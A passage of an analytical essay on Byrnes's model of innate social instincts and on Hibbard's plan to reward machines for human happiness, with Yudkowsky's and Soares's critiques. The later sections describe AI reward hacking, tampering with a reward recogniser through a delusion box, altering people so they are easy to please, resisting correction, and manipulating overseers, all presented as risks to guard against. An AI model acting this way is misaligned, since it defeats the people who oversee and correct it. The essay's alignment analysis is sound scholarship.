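The predictor also has to learn from the right thoughts. In Byrnes's example, someone is daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider scuttles into view. If the predictor learned from whatever the cortex was doing at that moment, the person might come to feel jumpy at the thought of Taylor Swift. Byrnes proposes that the detector draws both the person's eyes and their attention to the spider, which interrupts the daydream. He also proposes that the predictor learns only while the person is attending to what they can see, not to something imagined or remembered.

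The detector would then direct attention and supply a label at the same time. Experiments in which newborns follow faces are evidence only that it directs attention.

### A telephone call and a doll

A small invented example shows why it matters when the predictor learns. Suppose a child's predictor adds up the evidence from several cues:

p = Σ wᵢ × cᵢ

Here cᵢ is 1 if a cue, such as a friend's face or voice, is present and 0 if it is not. The weight wᵢ is how much the predictor relies on that cue, and p is its prediction of the detector's signal. The weights start at 0 and change according to the rule

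Δwᵢ = η × a × (s − p) × cᵢ

To keep the example simple, the child's only inborn detector is for faces. The signal, s, is 1 when the detector responds and 0 otherwise. The attention gate, a, is 1 when the predictor can learn and 0 otherwise. The learning rate, η, is 0.5.

| Event | Cues | s | a | p | Face weight afterwards | Voice weight afterwards | Cloth weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
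| The child meets a friend | Face, voice | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| The friend telephones, gate open | Voice | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| The friend telephones, gate closed | Voice | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| After the closed-gate call, the child gets a cloth doll | Face, cloth | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| The child meets the friend again | Face, voice | 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.25 |

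In both versions of the telephone call, the voice alone produces a prediction of 0.5, so the child responds to the friend as a person, though less strongly than when they are in the same room. If the gate is open, the missing face counts as an error, and the predictor halves the weight of the voice. After five such calls, the weight would be less than 0.02. If the gate is closed, the child can talk to the friend on the telephone for years without losing the response.

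Byrnes thinks people also have an inborn detector for voices, so a real telephone call would weaken the response less. But thinking about an absent friend sets off no detector, so without the gate, every such thought would weaken the response to the next one.

The gate does not help with the doll, because the doll's painted face sets off the detector while the child is looking at it, and the predictor learns as usual. The face and cloth weights now add up to 1, and the doll produces twice as strong a response as the friend's voice. More time with the doll will not correct this, because the detector keeps firing as predicted. The predictor has learned what sets off the detector, which is not quite the same as what a person is.

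The doll even weakens the response to the friend. The next time the friend appears, the friend's face and voice together produce a prediction of 1.25, which is too high, so the predictor reduces both weights.

The robot that learned about people from their replies could tolerate many wrong labels because its errors varied, but a doll produces the same error every time. More detectors might help, for example if the flag came on fully only when a face also moved or spoke. Byrnes proposes that several detectors feed the flag but does not specify how the brain combines them.

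### Reading someone else's feelings

The flag shows only that you are thinking about someone. To produce compassion, the Steering Subsystem also needs a signal of how that person feels. Byrnes's earlier account uses the example of seeing a man get punched in the stomach. A predictor has learned which thoughts come just before you cringe, including the thought of a punch to your own stomach. The thought of a punch to his stomach activates some of the same neurons, so the predictor responds too, but weakly.

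Byrnes calls this a transient empathetic simulation. It lasts a fraction of a second, happens involuntarily, and does not have to lead to kindness. Someone who enjoys a rival's pain must also have registered that the rival is in pain.

This predictor has the same problem as the one in the telephone example. Nothing has hit you, so each time you see someone else get hurt, the predictor should learn to ignore it. The Steering Subsystem also has to distinguish the other person's pain from your own. The 2024 account uses the flag to solve both problems. Suppose you look up and see Zoe, who is stressed:

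1. A detector responds to Zoe, switches on the flag and turns your attention to her.
2. For a moment, the flag reduces your attention to signals from inside your own body, such as your heartbeat.
3. The parts of your cortex that represent feelings no longer have to match your own body, so they settle on whatever fits your other thoughts. Those thoughts are about Zoe, so the feeling is stress.
4. A predictor that learned from your own stress responds.
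5. Because the flag is on, the Steering Subsystem treats this as information about Zoe. The predictor learns only while you attend to your own body, so it does not count the response as a mistake.

Byrnes adds that the brain needs at least two predictors of stress. If Zoe is a tyrannical boss, one predictor learns that the sight of her usually means stress for you. The other responds to how stressed she seems to be. Without both, the brain could mistake your dread of meeting her for a sign that she was anxious.

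On this account, social instincts can respond directly only to what other people feel, not to what they see or believe. You can work out that Zoe is looking at a saxophone, but your Steering Subsystem cannot use that information because it has no signal for saxophones. It does have signals for pain, body temperature and goosebumps.

Byrnes's case for this step rests largely on introspection and elimination. He notices, for example, that he feels proudest of impressing a friend exactly when he imagines the friend being impressed. He also says he cannot think of another way to build most social instincts under his assumptions. That is a reason to investigate the idea, but there may be other ways he hasn't thought of.

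The animal evidence Byrnes cites is inconclusive. In one experiment, rats freed other rats from restraints only if they felt friendly towards them. He accepts that a simpler mechanism could explain this, such as an inborn liking for the squeaks of a contented rat. A better test would be whether an animal helps a companion whose trouble it can only infer, with no cry, squeak or smell for a detector to pick up.

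### Compassion, spite and the wish to be liked

Byrnes then combines the flag and the other person's apparent feeling with two more signals. One registers whether the person is a friend or an enemy. The other is a brief rise in arousal that reflects how much is at stake in dealing with them. He draws the circuit as a diagram, but a rough equation for it would be

r = k × f × u × v

where r is the reward and k is 1 if the flag is on and 0 if it is off. The value of f is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, u is the level of arousal, and v is positive if the person seems pleased and negative if they seem to be suffering. With invented numbers, seeing a friend in pain might give 0.8 × 0.5 × (−1) = −0.4, which is unpleasant. If the person is an enemy, with f at −0.8, the same pain gives +0.4. If your boss is as much a friend as the first person but matters twice as much to your life,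 her pain gives −0.8.

The same circuit could therefore produce both compassion and spite. Byrnes suggests that f depends partly on whether good things happen around a person, so that someone who feeds you when you are hungry starts to feel like a friend. He attributes the rest to other instincts that he has not worked out.

He also thinks that, because of this circuit, people learn over time to seek others' approval as well as their happiness. Eye contact switches on the flag especially strongly, and someone looking you in the eye is usually thinking about you. Much of the pleasure the circuit rewards is therefore pleasure that other people take in you.

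Byrnes developed these ideas in two posts in November 2025, *Social drives 1* and *Social drives 2*, which divide the circuit's rewards into four kinds:

| | The other person is not thinking about you | The other person is thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: you want them to be happy | Approval Reward: you want them to think well of you |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: you want them to suffer | Provocation Reward: you want to pick a fight with them |

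In the first post, Byrnes also explains how a thought alone can be rewarding or unpleasant. He thinks the predictors help to determine the reward itself, so believing that a spider is nearby is unpleasant even with your eyes shut. Otherwise, you could stop the unpleasantness by closing your eyes.

If the thought of a hungry baby is itself unpleasant, that could explain why a parent feeds a crying baby instead of just switching off the baby monitor. Switching it off would stop the unpleasant sound, but it would not help as long as the parent kept thinking about the baby.

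Byrnes says that Sympathy Reward gives people a reason to ignore suffering as well as to relieve it. They can look away, think about something else, stop seeing the victim as a person, decide that the victim is an enemy or unimportant, or persuade themselves that the victim is fine. He is puzzled that people do not always do this. He suggests that anxiety holds their attention, that they love the person, or that they like to imagine others admiring their compassion. The first two explanations depend on mechanisms outside the circuit.

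People can also feel sympathy for the wrong things. Byrnes mentions teddy bears and LaMDA, a Google chatbot that Blake Lemoine tried to help. The doll example shows how a teddy bear might trigger sympathy. A chatbot has no face, so it would have to trigger sympathy through what the predictors have learned about language and conversation.

In the second post, Byrnes argues that people give themselves small doses of Approval Reward by imagining how they look to others, perhaps 10,000 times a day. This would give them some reason to follow a norm even when nobody will find out. It would also encourage them to punish people who break norms, to show which side they are on. A commenter objected that the desire for approval can sustain punishment but cannot start it, because punishing someone wins approval only if people already understand what punishment means. Byrnes replied that punishment could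 begin with ordinary anger at people who get in the way, and later become a signal that others recognise. He said he had not worked out in detail how such a person comes to register as an enemy.

### Evidence from the brain

Much of the anatomy is guesswork. Byrnes's best guess is that the flag is in the medial preoptic part of the hypothalamus, where many small groups of neurons affect social behaviour. He thinks two other groups, which inhibit each other, represent friend and enemy, much as separate groups represent hunger and fullness. As far as he knows, nobody has found the friend and enemy groups.

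The face detector is harder to defend, because Byrnes wants it to work independently of the Learning Subsystem, but in adult monkeys the superior colliculus seems to get its information about faces through the visual cortex, which is part of that subsystem. He is not committed to the colliculus and suggests that a neighbouring structure may do some or all of the face detection. He could also argue that the first stage of the visual cortex is orderly enough for an inherited circuit to use, since its neurons respond to simple edges and form a predictable map. The detector could then still be inborn, but the distinction between his two subsystems would be less clear.

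Adam Marblestone, who wrote the Asterisk essay, finds the general scheme plausible and cites evidence from several animals. A disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one might expect if evolution had put many specific instructions there. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of a learning centre, so one brain can train many predictors at once. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to how closely a note matches an older bird's song, which means the reward depends on something the bird has learned.

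These findings support the idea that inherited circuits train many learned ones, and that learned information can feed back into reward. They do not show that any animal reads another's feelings the way Byrnes describes. Marblestone calls the theory "far from validated in its details". He thinks testing it properly would take large brain-mapping projects and probably more than a few years.

Byrnes has also changed his account several times. He used to think that people want approval from those they admire, but in 2024 he decided that this desire depends instead on how high the stakes feel. In June 2026 he added a note to an older essay, *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, advising readers to skip it because his later work had replaced most of it. Some of his predictions remain untested. For example, he expects people with weak arousal, such as thrill-seekers, to care more about status relative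 to compassion, but says he has not checked.

### When learned concepts change

A commenter on Byrnes's 2022 post raised a different problem. A predictor learns to respond to certain patterns of activity in the cortex, but those patterns may change as the cortex keeps learning. If half of the activity that once represented a friend's voice moved to other neurons, a predictor with fixed weights would respond only half as strongly. The commenter thought this would be especially serious for an AI that learned quickly.

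In Byrnes's sketch of imprinting in geese, a crude detector trains a "mommy" predictor for a few hours after hatching, and then the predictor stops learning for good. The gosling is rewarded for being near whatever the predictor has learned to recognise. One objection is that nothing would correct the predictor if the gosling's representation of its mother later changed.

Byrnes was unsure whether this happens in real brains, which seem to overwrite old learning less than artificial networks do. He considered a rule under which a predictor that was more than 95 per cent confident would train itself to be completely confident. This might keep the predictor responding to the real mother as the brain's representation of her changed, or it might gradually train the predictor to respond to noise. He also suggested that an older goose might switch to another mechanism, such as a liking for familiar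 geese.

His later account of human instincts is less vulnerable, because the detectors can keep training the flag's predictor throughout life. Each meeting with a friend would help correct changes in how the brain represents that friend. But the detectors can't correct the predictor's responses to people you will never meet, or to new kinds of being. An AI might form many concepts of such people and beings, and its designers would need another way to tell whether its sympathy still applied to the right things.

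### How far Turner agrees

Byrnes's proposal is compatible with Turner's argument that the genome cannot access learned values. Turner thinks genes cannot directly specify a circuit that responds when you think about your family. Byrnes proposes a flag that comes on when you think about a person, but he divides the wiring between genes and learning. Genes connect a detector to the senses and a predictor to the detector, and learning then connects the predictor to the concept. Turner accepts the genetic step. A commenter who shares Turner's approach says they both agree that genes can shape learned concepts through the senses, as in imprinting.

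Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) give both of them some support in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*. They point out that the genome can hold orders of magnitude less information than is needed to specify an arbitrary brain circuit, so genes cannot list every connection in the cortex. This does not prove that the cortex starts out random, because genes could still contain compact rules that produce much useful structure.

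Turner and Byrnes differ more over how many instincts crude signals can explain. When a commenter suggested that genes might use rough proxies for concepts such as being cheated, Turner replied that he could not think of one that would work reliably. Insults are among his hardest cases because, unlike faces or voices, they have no characteristic shape or sound. To explain why they hurt, Byrnes would have to combine the flag with a reading of the other person's displeasure, which is one of the less certain parts of his proposal.

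### Whether it applies to language models

Language models learn about people from text, without any face detector or imprinting. A designer who wants such a model to have a concept of suffering does not need to build that concept from crude signals. Unlike genes, designers can also examine a network after training and show it examples of what they mean.

A system can understand suffering without wanting to prevent it. Byrnes gives the example of high-functioning sociopaths, who understand the world well but seem to lack some of the usual social instincts. He thinks an AI might need an inborn tendency to attend to people early in training, simply to learn what matters, but could become intelligent without compassion. Developers could therefore include the detector and leave out the social rewards.

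In *My AGI safety research* (2025), Byrnes describes two broad ways to make an AI want the right things. Designers could shape its desires directly, for example by making it want to follow the law, or they could give it a reward function based on human social instincts and let its desires develop from there. Byrnes thinks an AI that keeps learning from rewards as it works will eventually lose desires that its rewards do not support, so the second approach matters most for that kind of AI.

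Byrnes expects advanced AI to take this form because he doubts that language models will become true general intelligence. Marblestone says that many AI researchers disagree, and that if they are right, Byrnes's model contributes little to AI safety. Language models have improved greatly since Byrnes began this work, so the proposal's relevance to AI is less certain than its interest as a theory of the brain. Marblestone also warns that even a perfect understanding of how the brain steers itself might not help people steer a superintelligent machine.

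A designer who copied the circuit could leave parts of it out. Byrnes points out that fixing the friend-or-enemy signal at "friend" would remove spite, and that an AI could still oppose bullies out of sympathy for their victims. But the AI would recognise other people's feelings using predictors trained on its own, so if it had never felt anything like spite, it might not recognise spite in someone else. Byrnes thinks the AI may need a very low level of spite, or spite only during training.

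### Building and testing the circuit

Nobody seems to have built the whole circuit. The program that learned about hands from the things they move shows that crude labels can train a more capable recogniser. This supports a part of the proposal that Byrnes was already confident about, but the program had no flag, feelings or rewards. A commenter on the 2022 post planned to test a related chain of instincts in a simulated environment but reported no results. Byrnes spent 2025 trying to apply his ideas to AI and described the work as slow and difficult.

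Byrnes suggests looking for the flag by first finding a face detector, then tracing where it sends signals and studying each of those places. A complete wiring diagram of a mouse brain, which he thinks is possible within years, would make this easier.

Computer simulations could test some of the logic sooner. Researchers could give simulated agents a crude detector and a predictor, let only some of the agents control when their predictor learns, and see which ones still responded to companions they could no longer see. They could then add dolls, and agents that hid their distress. If an agent helped a companion that was hiding its distress, the helper's rewards would have come to depend on more than its detector could pick up.

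## Hibbard's proposal to reward machines for human happiness, and its critics

Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed a much simpler plan for giving machines social rewards two decades before Byrnes did. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) suggested first building "relatively simple machines" that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what these machines had learned into far more intelligent machines as innate values, rewarding them when people were happy and punishing them when people were unhappy. The trained recogniser would function like an inborn detector that delivers primary reward.

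Hibbard preferred this to rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, because rules are ambiguous and he worried that a superintelligent machine would look for loopholes in them, as a lawyer might. He also wanted the machines to predict people's future happiness, health and wealth, and to treat those predictions as rewards.

Hibbard saw some of the dangers himself. A machine that maximised average happiness might cause the deaths of unhappy people, so he modelled its behaviour on a mother who values each of her children and helps where the need is greatest. He also suggested rewarding a machine for human company only when people wanted to be with it, because otherwise it might force itself on them.

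### Tiny smiling faces

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had criticized Hibbard's proposal by 2003. He argued that such a machine would also be rewarded for drugging people or for making "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". In *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Hibbard (2003) replied that a baby starts with simple values about touch, warmth, milk, smiles and sounds, which grow into a rich set of values about its mother as it learns. He added that he loves the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but has never considered replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

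In the better-known version of the objection, from a book chapter circulated in 2006, Yudkowsky asked whether a superintelligence with Hibbard's reward would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard (2006) replied in an email headed *Re: Two draft papers* that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, they could also build a recogniser more accurate than any human that tiny pictures would not fool. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he called the objection contradictory because the AI would have to be clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a person.

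This fits poorly with the 2001 article, in which engineers first build relatively simple recognisers. Making the machine that pursues the reward more intelligent does not improve those recognisers.

In his second reply (2006), Yudkowsky distinguishes telling two things apart from classifying them as people would. Any computer can tell a smiley face from a smiling person, because the two pictures have different pixels. But the pixels do not determine which picture should count as happiness. The three-by-three grid used earlier for face detectors allows 2⁹ = 512 pictures, and so 2⁵¹² ways of sorting them into "happy" and "not happy". After a trainer has labelled 500 of the pictures, 2¹² = 4,096 of those ways still agree with every label. The learner's choice among them depends on how it generalises.

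Yudkowsky illustrates this with a story, possibly untrue, about a network that the US Army trained to find camouflaged tanks. It classified all the researchers' photographs correctly but did no better than chance on the Pentagon's. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather rather than tanks.

In his last email of the exchange (2006), Hibbard answered that people broadly agree on how to classify things, including that a tiny smiley face is not a human being, so an AI rewarded for agreeing with them would learn their categories. This is a good reply to the argument about classification, because modern systems trained on huge collections of pictures and text have learned many human categories without anyone spelling out the boundaries.

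In *Magical Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky also argues that Hibbard's proposal could fail even if the AI learned to recognise exactly the expressions that Hibbard would call smiles. While the AI is weak, it can produce smiles only by pleasing its programmers, but once it is powerful enough, it can wire someone's face into a permanent smile and make copies. It might understand that the person is miserable, but it would still do this if its reward depended only on the smile.

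Hibbard could fairly object that he wanted to reward happiness, and that voices and posture would reveal the misery. His proposal is therefore better than one that rewards smiles alone, but the machine would still produce whatever its recogniser classified as evidence of happiness.

### Letting people correct the recogniser

Hibbard had already changed the plan in 2004, when he proposed two sets of learning processes in *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research*. One would keep learning to recognise people and their happiness, and would be rewarded when people agreed with it. The other would learn how to act, and would be rewarded for happiness as the first set currently recognised it. During the 2006 exchange, Hibbard said he now repudiated fixed recognition.

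Yudkowsky thought this did not solve the problem, since an AI could make tiny speakers that chirped approval. The revised plan is also partly circular, because the people whose agreement counts are those the system currently recognises as people. If the system ever accepted a talking doll as a person, the doll's approval would count the next time the system updated its idea of a person.

Hibbard asked Yudkowsky to criticise a stronger version of the plan, in which the AI would classify people as accurately as a human does, count the dead as maximally unhappy, and give unhappiness more weight than happiness. It would also combine people's scores by a method such as averaging, so that it had no reason simply to increase the number of people.

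Averaging does not remove the incentive to make dolls if the recogniser mistakes them for people. Suppose 8 billion people have an average happiness of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, and each doll scores 1. Adding 8 billion dolls raises the average to 0.8, and adding 72 billion raises it to 0.96. The proposal therefore depends on the recogniser never making that mistake, even when a superintelligence designs the doll.

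### The error Hibbard accepted

In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) acknowledged that his proposal had a serious flaw, because the AI would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. This was not the flaw Yudkowsky had described. Hibbard still considered the smiley-face argument mistaken, but said that his admission had made it moot. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) predicts that Hibbard's machine would mass-produce cheap animatronic figures. It cites the 2012 note as evidence that Hibbard had accepted this flaw, but the note is about changes to real people.

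Hibbard's replacement, in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, starts from a different problem. A machine must be powerful to learn human values accurately, but making it powerful is unsafe until it knows them. He therefore divides the work between two agents. The first only observes people and reports a model of the world that includes each person's values. Many safe, human-level AI systems talk to people on its behalf, so it never acts in the world itself. The second agent uses the finished model to decide what to do.

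To evaluate a possible future, the second agent asks its model of each person how good that future would be. Hibbard noticed that the result depends on when the modelled person answers. In these invented ratings, the machine can either improve people's lives or alter people so that anything pleases them:

| Future | Rating by the people of that future | Rating by people today |
|---|---|---|
| The machine improves people's lives | 0.80 | 0.80 |
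| The machine alters people so that anything pleases them | 0.99 | 0.10 |

A machine that goes by people's future ratings will alter the people, so Hibbard had his machine go by today's ratings, which will lead it to improve their lives instead. He also had it average over a list of the people alive when the second agent starts work, so it gains nothing by creating people who are easier to please. The list would also exclude dolls. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) calls the failure he was trying to prevent "corrupting the reward generator", where the generator is people.

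This answers the flaw he had admitted, but it depends heavily on how the modelled people judge the future. Hibbard has each of them explore a simulation of a short stretch of it and then rate it. A machine that seeks the highest ratings will favour futures that make a good impression on a short visit, and some of those may have faults that take years to notice.

Hibbard later felt he had been on the right track. In *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"* (2019), he points out that Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, had published a book with very similar ideas.

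### What a more accurate recogniser would cure

Hibbard and Yudkowsky often seem to be arguing about different failures. A recogniser can make mistakes on unusual inputs, an agent can seek out the inputs that cause those mistakes, or an agent can tamper with the recogniser. The flaw Hibbard accepted is a fourth kind, in which the recogniser works properly but the agent changes the people.

| Failure | Example | Would a more accurate recogniser cure it? |
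|---|---|---|
| The recogniser makes mistakes on unusual inputs | It takes a doll for a happy child | Mostly, if it is accurate on those inputs too |
| The agent seeks out inputs that cause mistakes | It builds a doll factory | Only if the agent can't find any remaining mistake |
| The agent tampers with the recogniser | It sets the output permanently to "happy" | No |
| The agent changes the people | It makes them easy to please | No |

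High accuracy on ordinary inputs does not guarantee high accuracy on strange ones. For example, the face-detecting networks that Zhao and colleagues retrained did well on ordinary pictures but were more easily fooled by face-like objects. More training on such objects would probably help, and Hibbard's reply about accuracy is strongest here.

The reply is weaker when an agent is looking for the recogniser's mistakes. Suppose, for example, that a recogniser wrongly reports a happy person in one out of every million possible scenes. Someone testing it on a few thousand photographs would probably never see a mistake. A machine that could search a billion scenes would find about a thousand, and could choose whichever was easiest to create. If the recogniser were ten times as accurate, the machine would still find about a hundred.

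Even a simple search can find solutions that nobody expected. Soares describes a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell had a program evolve an electronic circuit that would oscillate. The program passed its test by turning the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby machines. The experiment shows that a search can exploit a gap in a test without understanding what the test is for. It did not involve a learned recogniser of people, so it cannot show how often a social detector would fail.

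Tampering needs a different remedy, because it lets the agent gain reward without finding anything that looks like a happy person. If the reward depends on images from the agent's camera, the agent can cover the camera with a screen that shows happy people. Ring and Orseau called such a device a delusion box and argued that agents that learn from reward would use it. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed that the agent's goals should depend on its model of the world, which it learns from both its observations and its own actions. An agent whose model included the screen it had put over its camera would not treat the pictures as evidence of anyone's happiness.

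The proposal raises the symbol grounding problem again. The designers have to identify "happy people" in a model that the machine hasn't learned yet, and Hibbard acknowledges that their description may match nothing in it. Even a description that works at first may stop working. Soares imagines programmers who want a machine to make diamond and have a method for finding the carbon atoms in its model of the world. If the machine then learns nuclear physics and its new model contains only protons, neutrons and electrons, the method may no longer find any carbon.

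### Why crude detectors work for animals

Animals have crude detectors too, and the toy face template could not distinguish a face from a power socket. Yet most chicks end up following a hen, partly because a chick can only walk towards things that already exist and can't make new ones. Rats behave differently when they can produce the reward directly. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, mentions a 1954 experiment in which a rat could push a bar to send current into the reward centre of its brain. People, who have more power over their surroundings than any other animal, make dolls for their children and use contraceptives. A highly capable machine would be even less protected by limits on what it can make.

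A chick also usually grows up in surroundings much like those in which its detector evolved, near a hen rather than a laboratory's red box. An artificial agent could likewise start out among real people, but if it became powerful, it would change its surroundings, and more and more of the smiling faces it met would be ones it had made.

Other drives limit how far an animal will pursue any one reward. A person who loves company still has to eat and sleep. Designers could give a machine several drives with diminishing returns, for example by using the logarithm of each reward. The thousandth doll would then be worth much less than the first, and the machine would have more reason to turn to other things. But it would still gain a little from every extra doll, and might keep making them if it had plenty of resources. It could also find an easy way to fake each of its other rewards.

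The most promising protection is that learned values can oppose the original reward. Hibbard says he does not become a methamphetamine addict because he foresees that he would stop caring about his health and his wife, and he cares about them now. *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, a conference poster, lists specific friendships among the things people have to learn to value. A machine that had come to care about particular people might likewise refuse to replace them with dolls, even if the dolls would earn it more reward.

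That could work for an artificial agent, but its learned values would have to be right before it became powerful. They would also have to survive further learning, and Byrnes doubts they would if the machine's rewards did not support them. Even in people, learned values do not always prevent addiction.

### Keeping the reward connected to real people

Designers could use the crude detector only early in training and switch it off once the machine had learned about people. The machine would then gain nothing by building dolls to trigger the detector. This resembles Hibbard's example of the baby, and Byrnes's sketch of a gosling that stops learning who its mother is. But it is hard to know when the machine has learned the right thing. Yudkowsky points out in his first reply (2006) that a young AI cannot fill the galaxy with smiling faces, so nobody corrects it for doing so. Its trainers could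 check its values only in the situations it had met so far, and switching off the detector would not correct mistakes it had already learned.

Combining several cues makes accidental errors much rarer. If a face detector, a voice detector and a movement detector each make a mistake once in a thousand times, and their mistakes are independent, all three will be wrong together only once in a billion. But the mistakes are not independent when someone builds a doll that smiles, talks and waves, because it can fool all three detectors at once. Soares, quoting Russell, gives a general reason to expect this problem. A system whose goal depends on only some of the things people care about will often push the others to extremes. The animatronic figures score well on every cue the machine checks, even though they feel no happiness. Nobody knows how to list all the cues that matter.

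Another approach is to correct the reward function as faults appear. A commenter on Byrnes's essay *The era of experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem* suggested that evolution may have built complicated safeguards into the brain's wiring and learning rules to prevent the most damaging ways of exploiting rewards. Byrnes replied that he knew of no such safeguards, and that evolution could have solved the problem in ancestral conditions just by editing the reward function.

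The commenter then asked what stops a group of friends from doing nothing but admire one another. Byrnes answered that admiration is most rewarding when it comes from someone whose opinion feels important. If a friend will admire you whatever you do, there is less at stake, and their admiration becomes less exciting. If he is right, this extra condition keeps people from satisfying the reward through mutual admiration alone.

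But evolution had many generations to make such corrections, and it did not have to prevent every disaster. An AI could change the world faster than its designers could edit its rewards. Byrnes suggested that people might accept some uncertainty about what such an AI would come to want, as they do with each new generation of humans. The commenter objected that earlier generations could usually repair their predecessors' mistakes, whereas an AI might do something irreversible. Byrnes replied that he was claiming only that this might be the least bad option.

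Soares also doubts that correcting such failures one at a time would work. If designers require the smiles to come from real people, the machine may drug them, and if designers forbid drugs, it may stimulate the pleasure centres of people's brains. The machine may also resist correction, because one that already values animatronic figures can predict that more training would lead it to make fewer of them. That gives it a reason to remove the part of itself that learns from people. Soares knew of no complete design that avoided this resistance.

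Hibbard replaced fixed recognition with continual learning so that the machine would keep receiving new evidence, and continued contact with real people would provide it. The machine could also ask people about doubtful cases before acting, but Soares points out that it would have to know which questions mattered. He imagines a machine that asks about wind patterns in its first week and differences in elevation in its second, and doesn't ask whether happy people need brains until long after its programmers have lost interest.

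Contact also gives the machine chances to influence the people who are supposed to correct it. Hibbard suggested in 2001 that a machine be rewarded when people want to be with it, which would give it a reason to make itself hard to leave. If the machine judges the future by people's present values, it has less incentive to change those values. But if it never updated its record of them, it would be stuck with the opinions of whoever was alive when it started. Hibbard therefore has it relearn people's values periodically, though by then it may have had years to shape them.
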